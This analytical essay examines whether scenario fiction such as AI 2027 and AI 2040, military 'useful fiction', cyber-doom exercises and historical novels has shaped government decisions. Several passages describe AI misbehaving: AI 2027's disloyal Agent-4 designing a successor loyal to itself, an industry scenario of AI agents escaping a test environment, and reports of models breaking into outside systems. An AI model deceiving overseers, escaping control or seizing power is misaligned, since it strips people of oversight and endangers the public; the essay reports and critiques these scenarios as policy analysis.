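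Readers of *AI 2027* can choose between two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4, which designs a successor loyal to itself. The successor becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. China offers large concessions for a pause, and OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" Humanity does not survive. The "slowdown" ending came afterwards, to offer a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. In that version people keep control of AI, but very few of them hold the power. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 sequel by Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project, sums up the two outcomes as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power, and recommends neither.

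In AI 2027, American diplomats sketch an AI treaty in August 2027. Large datacentres are hard to hide, and nuclear treaties offer a starting point, but officials prefer to extend the American lead, and China's overtures go nowhere. This account of how a treaty fails is plausible, but it gives little detail about the treaty's terms.

### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project later applied scenario writing to policy in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. The group asks anyone with a proposal to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether everyone in the story has already done what best serves their own interests. Being unable to write such a story is a bad sign for the proposal, but writing one is only a minimum requirement, like the blueprint a builder submits with a bid.

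People who talk of beating China to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work, rarely say what the United States should do after winning. The writer Gwern asked what Washington would do with a year's lead. It could sabotage Chinese laboratories, sell them access, or enjoy the economic growth until they caught up. A law making AI companies liable for harm would hardly affect a central decision in AI 2027. In the autumn of 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain must either risk losing control of its AI system Agent-4 or lose its lead, and the prospect of a lawsuit matters little to that choice.

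The best evidence that the method works is that it changed their own plan. They wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman coder. When they wrote this down, they realised that neither side could verify such a deal, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They then added a crash programme to develop it and moved verification up their list of real-world priorities. People could have argued for a pause in the abstract for years without noticing that the verification technology had to come first.

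The liability example is weaker. The law fails because the scenario was designed around a race and a disloyal model. The post concedes that someone mainly worried about criminals misusing AI would write a different story, in which liability might do well. Scenario scrutiny can therefore show that a policy does not fit a given danger, but it cannot show which danger to prepare for. The post also concedes that a story hides which details its author is sure of, takes longer to read than a list of principles, and can make its author overconfident. It says the biggest risk may be clinging to one scenario, since people judge easily imagined events to be more likely. One reader commented that the test assumes leaders follow their interests, which some leaders do not.

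*AI 2040* is the method's first big product. Its "Plan A" would delay superintelligence, AI far better than people at everything, until 2040. Under the plan, all AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and the great powers keep one another in check through "mutually assured compute destruction". Axios' *First look* (2026) presented *AI 2040* as an argument that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down. The supplements cover secret AI projects and ways the deal might decay, where a hopeful author would be tempted to gloss over problems. But the same people wrote the plan and judged whether the story was plausible, so the test would be more convincing if a critic of the plan had written the other side's moves.

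### What Vance took from it

The best-known government reader of *AI 2027* is JD Vance, the US vice president. In May 2025 Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist who had recently interviewed Kokotajlo, asked Vance about AI. Vance said he was "worried about this stuff" and had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause, and Americans might then end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

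People who wanted a pause disagreed about whether Vance's reaction was good news. Some thought the scenario had failed completely, because its most powerful reader had come away worrying about China. Others replied that Washington had been competing with China for a decade, and that getting a vice president even to consider a pause was remarkable for one piece of writing. Zvi Mowshowitz called Vance's thoughts on AI "remarkably good" in his weekly newsletter (*AI #117*).

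Both sides were guessing at what Vance would have said had he not read AI 2027. He already held the competitive view in February 2025, two months before publication, when he told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The scenario was therefore probably not the source of that view. His uncertainty about a pause was newer and fits what he had just read, though Douthat also invited it with his question.

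AI 2027 supports either reading. A reader who stops in the summer of 2027 has read about a Chinese theft, a narrowing lead and a White House that tightens security. The case against racing depends on Agent-4's disloyalty, which comes late and can't be proved by the characters. Vance's answer is also close to the argument that wins in the race ending, where fear of a rival two months behind outweighs evidence that the AI is untrustworthy. AI 2027 makes that argument very persuasively, even if it was meant as a warning.

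According to the AI Futures Project blog, Kokotajlo also testified on 30 September 2026 to a US Senate subcommittee whose responsibilities include disaster management. The invitation shows that senators took him seriously, perhaps as much for his years at OpenAI as for the story.

### Fiction, science and the name

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry's promises, objected that readers were taking a work of fiction for science. His objection is more specific than the general one that each added step makes a long plot less likely. The charts, research supplements and dozens of footnotes in *AI 2027* may lead readers to give the scenario's theft of Agent-2 some of the credibility that belongs to the trend in coding tasks.

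The charts also deserved less trust than they got. The authors later found an error in the curve for the length of coding tasks. The model's median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland, who helped build the model, gave 2030 as his own median in the published forecast, allowing for factors the model left out. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. His judgement was better than the model's estimate, which is to his credit as a forecaster but awkward for anyone who took the model as the scientific part of the forecast.

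Marcus's objection applies less to the scenario's dates, which anyone could check, but the argument intensified in 2025 as those dates slipped. In July the authors moved their median forecast later by a year and a half. In November Kokotajlo said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now expected AGI around 2030. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, replied that people who call something *AI 2027* and expect 2030 six months later should change the name. On 22 November the authors added a note to the top of the page saying that 2027 had been their most likely year, that their medians had been somewhat later, and that they did not know when AGI would arrive.

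Krishnan was right about the name, because few officials who hear of a document called *AI 2027* will read the footnote saying that its authors thought a later date more likely than not. But he overstated the change in their forecasts, since their medians had been later than 2027 from the start. By January 2026 the authors were complaining of "substantial errors" in news reports about their forecasts, in a post that Longterm Wiki has copied.

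### The authors' own grades

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo scored each numerical prediction by how fast progress had been relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. They estimated overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

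The predictions in AI 2027 varied widely in accuracy. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The leading American companies were within about two months of one another, whereas the scenario put the fictional company OpenBrain three to nine months ahead. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was almost exactly on schedule against a corrected curve, but a third behind the faulty curve that was published.

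The 65% figure can be used to adjust the scenario's dates. The scenario's "takeoff", from automated coding to superintelligence, fills 2027, beginning 21 months after publication and ending after 32. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 49 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030. This assumes that the rest of the scenario unfolds at the speed of its first nine months, which is doubtful because progress accelerates in the scenario.

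The forecast dates then moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. They define this milestone as the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts slightly again and raised its estimate of actual progress to between 70% and 90% of the pace the scenario predicted. Part of that rise may come from the choice of predictions, because the calculation no longer included the predictions for mid-2025 test scores, such as the one for SWE-bench.

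The August forecast relies most on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In the simplest version, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate:

*u*(*t*) − 1 = (*u*₀ − 1) × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Here *u*₀ is today's uplift and *d* is the doubling time. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 today, that the doubling time is five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives the spring of 2028.

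The forecast date depends heavily on uplift, which nobody has measured well. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April 2026, put their own uplift at about 4, which gives a date of September 2027. Kokotajlo's lower bound, from a METR study, is 1.04, which gives spring 2030. Two other methods, based on revenue and on the length of coding tasks, produced dates close to the uplift method's. The forecasters find this encouraging, but the same few people guessed the inputs to all three methods, and they admit they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the update, lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60% because he thought the model was overconfident.

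These forecasts now describe what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically possible. Officials who read them as unconditional predictions would overlook the effects of government action.

FutureSearch, an outside forecasting company that studied the original model and expected everything to take longer, found the scenario far-fetched in 2025. A year later it wrote that many of the specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. The *AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent website, lists evidence for and against each prediction, though its author uses the AI Futures Project's own grades as one reference point.

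AI 2027's clearest failures are in politics. Its section on mid-2026, titled "China Wakes Up", has Beijing bring the country's AI companies together and put nearly half of China's AI computing power to work for them. In August the authors wrote that they would probably have heard by now if this had happened, and graded the section as more of a miss. The scenario's largest numerical error was in how much AI would matter to the public, although the authors suspect the survey they chose was a poor measure. Its estimate of China's lag behind the best American models was close, at about six months against a measured seven.

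The trends that *AI 2027* extended have held up fairly well, but its first big prediction about a government's decision, the Chinese national effort, is the part of the plot that has gone furthest wrong. That should matter to anyone who took the scenario as a reason to race. The events that frighten people most, the theft of a model and the emergence of a deceitful one, are set in 2027, so the grades so far are no evidence about them either way.

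### Scenarios for investors and ministries

Investors reacted to a scenario faster than any government has. In February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written as a memo looking back from June 2028. In the scenario, companies replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI, the people they lay off stop spending, and a financial crisis follows. Shares in several of the companies it named fell on the next trading day, though investors were also reacting to news about American tariffs, so the memo does not explain the whole fall. Some of the sellers may not have believed the scenario. A trader who doubts a scenario still has reason to sell if others are likely to take it seriously, while an arms control diplomat who doubts it has no such reason to act.

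Governments have mostly preferred to commission several scenarios at once. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published by Britain's Government Office for Science in June 2026, combines six unpredictable factors that would shape AI in different ways to make five stories. *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, also has five, ranging from a new "AI winter", in which progress and investment dry up, to an intelligence explosion. In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, has taken part in a workshop on scenarios of this kind.

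The British officials deliberately left their own government's policies out of the five scenarios so that departments could test a policy against all of them. This makes it easy to spot a policy that works in only one scenario, and it avoids the danger of clinging to one future, which worried Kokotajlo and his colleagues. The officials also expect the real future to contain elements of each scenario, so no event is likely to prove the set wrong. The method does not estimate how likely each scenario is, which a minister will need to know when deciding which one to spend money on first.

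## The case that stories mislead governments

The British officials who wrote five AI scenarios wanted departments to keep several futures in mind at once. Some critics think this is harder than it sounds, because a story affects what people pay attention to whether or not they believe it.

### Fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known critic of this kind, has warned for more than two decades that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. According to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, he coined that phrase in a 2003 talk. In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he complained that when he brought up advanced AI, people usually answered with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots.

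Yudkowsky thought that people who cited the *Terminator* films treated them as news from a planet much like Earth, where building a clever machine had led to nuclear war. He did not think they believed the films, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the war in the series. Yudkowsky caught himself doing this too. In one discussion, someone argued that brain implants would not make people much cleverer, because the most advanced character in a Vernor Vinge novel did not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was using events in a novel as evidence about real technology.

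Storytellers also have to leave out their doubts. Yudkowsky parodied a story that keeps them, in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. A novelist has to choose one, and readers never see the rejected possibilities. *AI 2027* had the same problem, since its median dates, which were later than the dates in the story, appeared only in a footnote.

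Yudkowsky's most important point is that singling out a specific future as worth discussing takes nearly all the evidence needed to believe in it. One bit of evidence doubles the odds that a claim is true. A future as specific as the one in *The Matrix*, where machines keep people in capsules, might be a "100-bit proposition", with starting odds of about 1 to 2¹⁰⁰. It takes 98 bits of evidence to bring the odds to 1 to 4, at which point the idea deserves a discussion, and five more to make them 8 to 1 in favour. People who begin by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true have skipped the search for possibilities worth discussing.

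Yudkowsky argued that people who start from these films picture robot armies in a long war and ask which side will win. They don't think about a machine so much cleverer than people that there would hardly be a war, or about how its behaviour would depend on the way people built it. A film can also make a danger too easy to dismiss. The Pentagon official who told Stuart Russell that experts saw no risk of a Skynet did not believe the plot of *The Terminator*, but he still treated it as the risk that autonomous weapons posed.

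In a 1980s fund-raising letter that Gray quotes in *There Will Be War!*, Asimov wrote that President Reagan did not seem to know where science ended and science fiction began, and that Reagan's love of the "Star Wars" missile shield could cost billions of dollars, or lives. Rob Lee, a security specialist, made a complaint closer to Yudkowsky's after AI researchers briefed US senators in September 2026. In *Secure What Is Already Here* (2026), he wanted to bring the conversation "down from Skynet versus curing cancer" to problems that security staff could already work on.

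The best reply is that officials who avoid fiction still start from something, usually the last real case. Earlier hijackings, not films, misled the FAA analysts who judged a suicide hijacking unlikely in 1999. Real cases did happen, but a handful of them can limit people's thinking as much as a story can, and there is no past case of an AI far more capable than its makers. Yudkowsky's advice to widen one's estimates and consider which questions matter is sound, but a ministry would struggle to turn it into a meeting agenda. UNIDIR's researchers can reply that delegates at their workshops use an invented battlefield to find out what they disagree about, and that nobody cites it as proof of anything.

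Yudkowsky also offered little evidence of how strong the effect is. He mentioned experiments in which glimpsing a single word shifted people's estimates, but psychologists have since failed to reproduce several famous results of that type. The 2013 Massachusetts survey, in which reminders of *The Terminator* made no significant difference, doesn't refute him, because it measured opinions and his claim is about which possibilities come to mind. A person can hold a steady opinion about killer robots and never think of any other danger from AI. The fallacy he describes is also hard to avoid. A reader later accused him of committing it himself by arguing through an invented dialogue, in which the author decides how well each side argues.

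### Futures that resemble one another

Armies that commission fiction say they want to widen their officers' imagination, but Anders Engberg-Pedersen, a Danish professor of comparative literature, finds the resulting futures strikingly similar. *Redskab i sikkerhedens tjeneste* ("A tool in the service of security"; Engberg-Pedersen 2026), an article for the weekly *Weekendavisen*, describes Singer and Cole's 2022 workshop in Tampa. Forty soldiers had to imagine political and military threats and turn them into short stories, the best of which were to go into an anthology for American special forces. An assignment like this limits the results from the start, since a soldier asked for a threat is unlikely to write about one that faded because two governments talked.

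Engberg-Pedersen's earlier work suggests why such stories might converge. *Martial Aesthetics* (2023), a history of what armies have borrowed from the arts, argues that American forces build imaginary worlds while ignoring what their opponents believe and want. In these worlds, foreign populations are a threat to eliminate or material to redesign. He accepts the 9/11 Commission's diagnosis of a failure of imagination but thinks the failure was in understanding other people, and that military scenarios do not supply this understanding. In *The Best of All Possible Wars* (2023), he recalls that Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, compared the commander to an artist but then withdrew the comparison because an enemy, unlike a sculptor's clay, can think and act.

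Engberg-Pedersen also worries that a commander who has won the same battle many times in a simulator may come to prefer fighting it to diplomacy, which is slow and offers no such proof of success. The US Army has been building One World Terrain, a three-dimensional simulation of the whole planet in which soldiers can rehearse an operation anywhere. In *The National Security Novel* (2025), he extends his criticism to Singer and Cole, whose work he sees as merging literature with policy and military strategy. He had already told a Danish newspaper, according to a blogger's translation in *The war and the future, fictional or not* (2022), that novels like *Ghost Fleet* help create a picture of a threat, which others can use to seek more money for rearmament.

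*The Uses and Limits of Speculative Fiction*, published by the US Air Force's Air University, compares three novels about a war between the United States and China. All three concentrate on the American side and give new technology, especially cyberweapons and autonomous machines, a misleading "magical quality". None of the novelists found a sensible strategic reason for the war. The review attributes this to the fact that a real war between the two countries would be a catastrophe with no clear end, rather than to a lack of imagination.

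Commissioned writers also follow rules that push them towards the same kind of story. Useful Fiction, Singer and Cole's company, tells customers that their goals, experiences and audiences "determine the best narrative". The preface to Dstl's British collection, *Stories From Tomorrow*, commits its writers to the "rules of the real", which keep out nonsense but probably also anything that researchers have not begun to study. An article in The Story notes that useful fiction has almost none of the ambiguity common in literary novels, because ambiguity does not help someone deploy submarines. Slocombe (2021) writes in *Militaries plunder science fiction for technology ideas* that armies take the genre's gadgets and ignore its criticism of society.

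Cole and Singer's *Operation LOCK-IN* (2026), written for a special operations event, follows this pattern. Small teams carry out a mission with strategic effect, using technology that will soon be available.

Singer and Cole have a good answer for *Ghost Fleet*. In New America's *Ghost Fleet, Ten Years Later* (2025), Singer says that when they began the novel in 2012, most people in national security expected a future of counterterrorism, and many believed the United States could coax China into partnership. A novel about war with China went against that view. Such a war has since become a standard scenario, which may be why *Ghost Fleet* looks typical now.

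Singer and Cole have also published criticism of their own customers. They edited *The Fourth Age*, an anthology for special operations forces. Audacy's *Special Ops Command publishes fictional anthology* describes one scenario in which commanders watch soldiers through drones and demand constant updates, and the question is whether the command can "get out of its own way". Adam-Ledunois and Damart also found great variety in 38 defence stories, but they looked at literary features, and two stories can differ in form while sharing the same enemy. A general's remark that the method brings "a completely different mindset" is weak evidence because it appears in *Proven Impact*, Useful Fiction's page of testimonials.

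The French stories fit Engberg-Pedersen's description only in part, because their threats vary widely even though the army usually has to respond.

The resemblance between these stories would matter little if the writers had reached the same future independently, because their agreement would then be some evidence for it. But NATO's transformation command, American special forces and Australia's defence college have all commissioned useful fiction, according to the preface to *Stories From Tomorrow*, and Singer and Cole work for several armies. A minister who finds the same war in stories from three allies may therefore be reading the same few writers.

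### Thirty years of cyber doom

Sean Lawson, a communication scholar, is more interested in who benefits from a frightening story. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) describes a "script" that American officials and companies have followed for thirty years. They treat a catastrophic cyberattack as inevitable, assume that the public will panic, and predict that the government will act only after an attack unless the scenario frightens it into acting sooner. When serious people rehearse a disaster, journalists then take the rehearsal as evidence that the disaster is likely.

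Lawson begins the history with RAND, the research organisation that helped invent modern wargaming. In the 1990s RAND named a planning method after *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. Players deal with a future crisis and its aftermath, then return to the present to decide what the government should do to prevent it. A 1996 study used the method to consider which security research the Pentagon's DARPA should fund. Its scenario was a crisis in the Middle East in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States.

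Later exercises were more theatrical. In February 2010 the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, staged Cyber ShockWave, in which former officials played the president's advisers. In the scenario, malicious software spread through smartphones, phone and internet services failed, and the power went out across much of the eastern United States. CNN broadcast the exercise, whose corporate partners included Symantec, which sold security software. Lawson also lists films that he considers little more than marketing for such companies. An analyst cited by the Cato Institute similarly charged that the interests of a "public-private complex" had inflated the threat.

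The predictions have overstated the scale of cyberattacks. In October 2026, with the United States at war with Iran, Lawson wrote that cyberattacks had so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. Lawson's *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2011) had compared cyber-doom scenarios with past disasters, which Technology Liberation Front's *Sean Lawson tempers cyber doom* (2011) lists as blackouts, the attacks of 11 September and Hurricane Katrina. It judged the scenarios unrealistic. CSIS's *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that catastrophe scenarios do not fit how opponents plan. Optimists quoted in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) pointed out that states had never answered a cyberattack with conventional force.

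Smaller versions of the attacks did happen. Hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours in December 2015. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led an American company to shut its fuel pipeline for several days, and drivers on the east coast queued to fill their tanks. The exercises correctly anticipated attacks on power and fuel, but they greatly exaggerated how much would fail and for how long.

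Lawson argued in *Beyond Cyber Doom*, a policy brief from the same period, that such thinking produces the wrong remedies. He objected to a centralised, military approach that included a Cyber Command and proposals for an "Internet kill switch", and wanted systems that could recover from failure. His advice still looks sound, but the history does not show that exercises led to the Cyber Command. The Pentagon created it after discovering a real intrusion into its classified networks in 2008.

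The exercises on the list also differ too much to support a single conclusion. They include Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which government hackers broke into real Pentagon systems with tools anyone could obtain. Its blackouts were invented, but the hackers found real weaknesses in the networks, just as the FAA's testers found gaps at airports.

Lawson concedes that planning ahead is important and that researchers have made wargaming more rigorous. People paid to tell a story can also be right. But Symantec would have wanted Cyber ShockWave on television whether or not the danger was real, so it makes sense to look for evidence outside the exercise.

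### The AI companies' "day after"

Lawson's October article responded to Curi's Axios report, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (2026). Curi reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what might happen after a catastrophic AI event. They thought it would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Lawson thinks new people are telling an old story. He calls the exercises "unofficial fiction" that companies use to try to shape policy from outside, and thinks their audience is Congress.

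Curi's report supports Lawson's claim about the audience. She wrote that the planning "focuses mainly on racing to educate members of Congress" and that executives want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. Her evidence for the prediction is weaker than Lawson's summary suggests. He wrote that the companies expect the event within six to twelve months, but Curi attributed that estimate to "many AI industry insiders". An OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company's scenarios "are not treated as inevitable", and Anthropic declined to comment.

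Lawson's claim about the news media is better supported. Within hours of Curi's report, Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026) had put the word "inevitable" in its headline. Tech Times UK's *AI Companies Reportedly Expect a Major Disaster Within 12 Months* (2026) attributed the insiders' estimate to the companies themselves.

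It is harder to say what the companies would gain by frightening Congress. Their planners assumed that Democrats would win the midterm elections and move quickly to shut AI down after a disaster, and much of the exercise was therefore about protecting the companies from the public's reaction. Fear of AI had already cost them money. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another after officials judged it too capable. A company might still accept some regulation if it could help write it. Ed Finn, who directs a centre for science and fiction at Arizona State University, subtitled *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) "The singularity is near, but the IPO is nearer," which suggests he suspects a commercial motive.

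Officials have also sought this kind of rehearsal. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes an exercise that the US government's cybersecurity agency ran at Microsoft's offices. And the companies have told Congress about products they had already built. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) describes the two companies briefing committee staff on models that could find and exploit security flaws, one of which Anthropic had withheld from public release for that reason.

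Events in 2026 also fit Lawson's argument less well than those of the previous thirty years had. In one scenario in Curi's report, a swarm of AI agents escapes from a company's test environment. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed by August that some of their models had broken into outside systems, which made the industry's "thought exercises" an urgent matter in Washington. Curi also describes a hacker who allegedly used Chinese AI models to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code where to sell it.

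Then the number of attacks rose sharply. In November, CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), and many of these attacks probably involved AI.

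This is strong evidence that the danger is real, which Lawson could be read as denying, but it also supports his view of the remedy. The British agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and said that good security practice would stop nearly all of them. None of these reports describes a country losing its banks, power or water. A legislator who had rehearsed only a blackout scenario might vote for the AI "kill switch" that some members of both parties support, when hospitals and small firms needed help installing updates.

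### What the critics would have to show

The three critics identify ways a story could mislead a government. To show that a story did so, they would have to compare the priorities officials set after hearing it with the priorities those officials would have set without it.

Lawson (2026), in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, comes closest to arguing that stories mislead governments. He argues that the attacks of 2001 followed a failure of "over active" imagination, in which officials pictured every new technological threat and did not know which to watch. They worried about cyberterrorism and biological weapons while al-Qaeda prepared to hijack aircraft. Lawson saw the interest in such threats firsthand as a student in 1999, when he worked on a database of chemical and biological terrorism. He thinks the same thing is happening now, as former officials cite the anniversary of the attacks to warn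 of AI-designed cyberattacks and diseases.

Officials did have those worries, but Lawson also needs to show that they drew attention or resources away from the effort against al-Qaeda. Intelligence agencies named bin Laden's group as the greatest danger in early 2001, so the exotic threats had not displaced it. Richard Clarke, the official who pressed hardest about al-Qaeda, was responsible at the White House for both terrorism and attacks on computer networks. A story about hackers did not cause the CIA's failure to pass on what it knew about Khalid al-Mihdhar. Lawson's case would be much stronger if staffing records or budgets showed that analysts had moved from al-Qaeda to computer attacks, or that a request for more counterterrorism money had lost out to a cyber programme.

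Supporting Yudkowsky's claim would take a similar comparison, showing that officials who began a discussion of AI with a film overlooked a danger that comparable officials noticed without one. Supporting Engberg-Pedersen's would take an army that neglected a threat its commissioned stories had left out, and some reason to think it would have prepared for that threat without the stories. In both cases, officials without stories would still have been guided by old wars, salesmen and last year's budget, which can also mislead a government.

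## Six stories said to have changed official decisions

Defenders of using fiction in government need the same comparison as its critics, but they usually offer examples instead. Six stories come up repeatedly, from a British spy novel of 1909 to a Tom Cruise film of 2023. In each case, someone with influence over policy came across the story, and a government then made a decision on the same subject. People remember the cases for that sequence, but on its own it is weak evidence that the story influenced the decision.

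### Le Queux's spies and the Secret Service Bureau (1909)

In William Le Queux's *Spies of the Kaiser* (1909), two young Englishmen pursue German agents who steal the plans of the Rosyth naval base, spy on a secret submarine and prepare for an invasion. Le Queux told readers that the stories were based on fact and that more than 5,000 German agents were at work in Britain. *In Service of Empire*, an article published by the CIA, conservatively estimates that 300 spy novels were printed between 1901 and 1914.

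Of all officials, Le Queux's friend James Edmonds, who ran the War Office's small counter-espionage section, took him most seriously. According to Christopher Andrew, MI5's authorised historian, readers wrote to Le Queux about suspicious foreigners and he passed their reports to Edmonds. On 30 March 1909 a sub-committee of the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the cabinet on strategy, met for the first time to consider foreign espionage. Edmonds told its members that the War Office had heard of five suspected cases in 1907 and 47 in 1908. Lord Esher, one of the members, drily asked him whether he was also worried about the number of German waiters in the country.

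The rise from five reported cases to 47 is poor evidence that spying increased. People who had read that a foreign barber might be a spy were more likely to report their barber, so the count partly reflected how many people had read Le Queux. The committee treated reports prompted by his fiction as independent confirmation of it.

But fear of Germany was already influencing policy. Hiley's *The Failure of British Espionage against Germany, 1907–1914* describes a group led by the military correspondent of *The Times* visiting Arthur Balfour, the leader of the opposition, in June 1907. They wanted his support for an official inquiry into a possible German attack, and brought a long memorandum on invasion that did not rely on Le Queux's two heroes.

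The sub-committee concluded in July 1909 that Germany had an extensive spy system in Britain, and the Secret Service Bureau began work that October. Its home section became MI5 and its foreign section MI6. The publisher of a modern edition of *Spies of the Kaiser*, which Hiley introduces, says the book played a major part in the creation of MI5 and sent its officers after "a non-existent enemy". Germany had a few agents in Britain, who mostly wanted to know about the Royal Navy, but the army of saboteurs waiting for an invasion was fictional.

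This is the most likely of the six stories to have changed a decision, because it supplied some of the evidence the committee considered. The institution Britain gained from it was useful but had the wrong target. As a naval power with a hostile rival, Britain would probably have set up a counter-espionage service before 1914 anyway, perhaps with a better idea of what to look for.

### *Red Alert*, Thomas Schelling and the hotline (1960–1963)

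Peter George, a former British air force officer, published the novel *Red Alert* in 1958 under the name Peter Bryant. In the novel, an American general believes that war with the Soviet Union is inevitable and that the United States will lose unless it strikes first, so he sends his bombers on his own authority. The two governments negotiate while the aircraft are in flight, and the US president offers to let the Soviets destroy an American city if one of theirs is destroyed.

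Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who had worked at RAND, discussed *Red Alert* in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in September 1960. Schelling (1960) complained that novelists had been more explicit than analysts about how a nuclear war might begin. He found most of the novels sketchy. In Nevil Shute's *On the Beach* the war starts with an Albanian bomb on Naples, and in Pat Frank's *Alas, Babylon* a stray rocket falls on the Syrian port of Latakia. But he thought *Red Alert* was more thoughtful than any nonfiction on the subject.

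Schelling assumed that George had invented the crucial details of how the US bomber force worked, so he did not take the novel's plot as evidence that a real general could do this. He was impressed that anyone could construct so plausible a story at all. He used it to find a gap in the experts' thinking, which covered preparations for war but not how two governments might behave at the brink of one. Using the novel this way avoids the mistake that Eliezer Yudkowsky calls generalizing from fictional evidence.

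Schelling's own argument began from the claim that accidents can trigger war only through somebody's decision. Suppose a leader gets an ambiguous warning and thinks there is a probability *p* that the other side is about to attack. Let *A* be what the leader's country would lose in a war it starts, and *B* the larger loss in a war the enemy starts. Striking first looks like the lesser evil when

*p* × *B* > *A*, or *p* > *A*/*B*

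If striking first would cut the losses from 100 to 60, the leader has a reason to attack once *p* passes 60%. If the country's missiles can survive a surprise attack, striking first might cut the losses only from 100 to 95, and the leader can wait until an enemy attack is almost certain. Each side also knows that the other is making this calculation, so protecting one side's forces gives both less reason to strike first.

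Schelling therefore wanted missiles in hardened sites and submarines, and was wary of cutting weapons so far that governments became nervous. He also wanted the two powers to be able to reassure each other by telling the other side that an accident had happened, sending observers, and negotiating quickly over who would relax an alert first. He did not mention a telephone or teletype line. In an essay that *Daedalus* reprinted decades later, Schelling (2005) called for exploring "military collaboration with potential enemies" as a wider field than disarmament.

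On 20 June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow, and it opened on 30 August. The novel *Red Alert* is said to have influenced this decision through Schelling, who advised the Kennedy administration on accidental war. But he had worked out much of his theory in a 1958 paper on the fear of surprise attack, before he wrote about the novel. Jess Gorkin, the editor of the magazine *Parade*, had campaigned publicly for a direct line since 1960, and American disarmament proposals in April 1962 included faster communications between governments. During the Cuban missile crisis that October, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to send, decode and translate.

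The crisis is enough to explain the hotline. The link was cheap and probably made both countries safer, but *Red Alert* deserves at most a small share of the credit, for helping Schelling make his case in public. The novel's influence on film is clearer. Stanley Kubrick read Schelling's article, contacted George and turned the novel into *Dr. Strangelove*.

### *The Day After* and Reagan's diary (1983)

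*The Day After*, an ABC television film, shows families in and around Lawrence, Kansas, before and after a Soviet nuclear attack. About 100 million Americans watched it on 20 November 1983. President Reagan had already seen it on tape at Camp David on the morning of 10 October. The Reagan Library's list of films shown to him omits it, so the evidence that he saw it comes from his own account.

In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day, Reagan called the film "powerfully done" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". He did not know whether it would help the anti-nuclear movement. He concluded that the country must keep a strong deterrent and make sure there was never a nuclear war.

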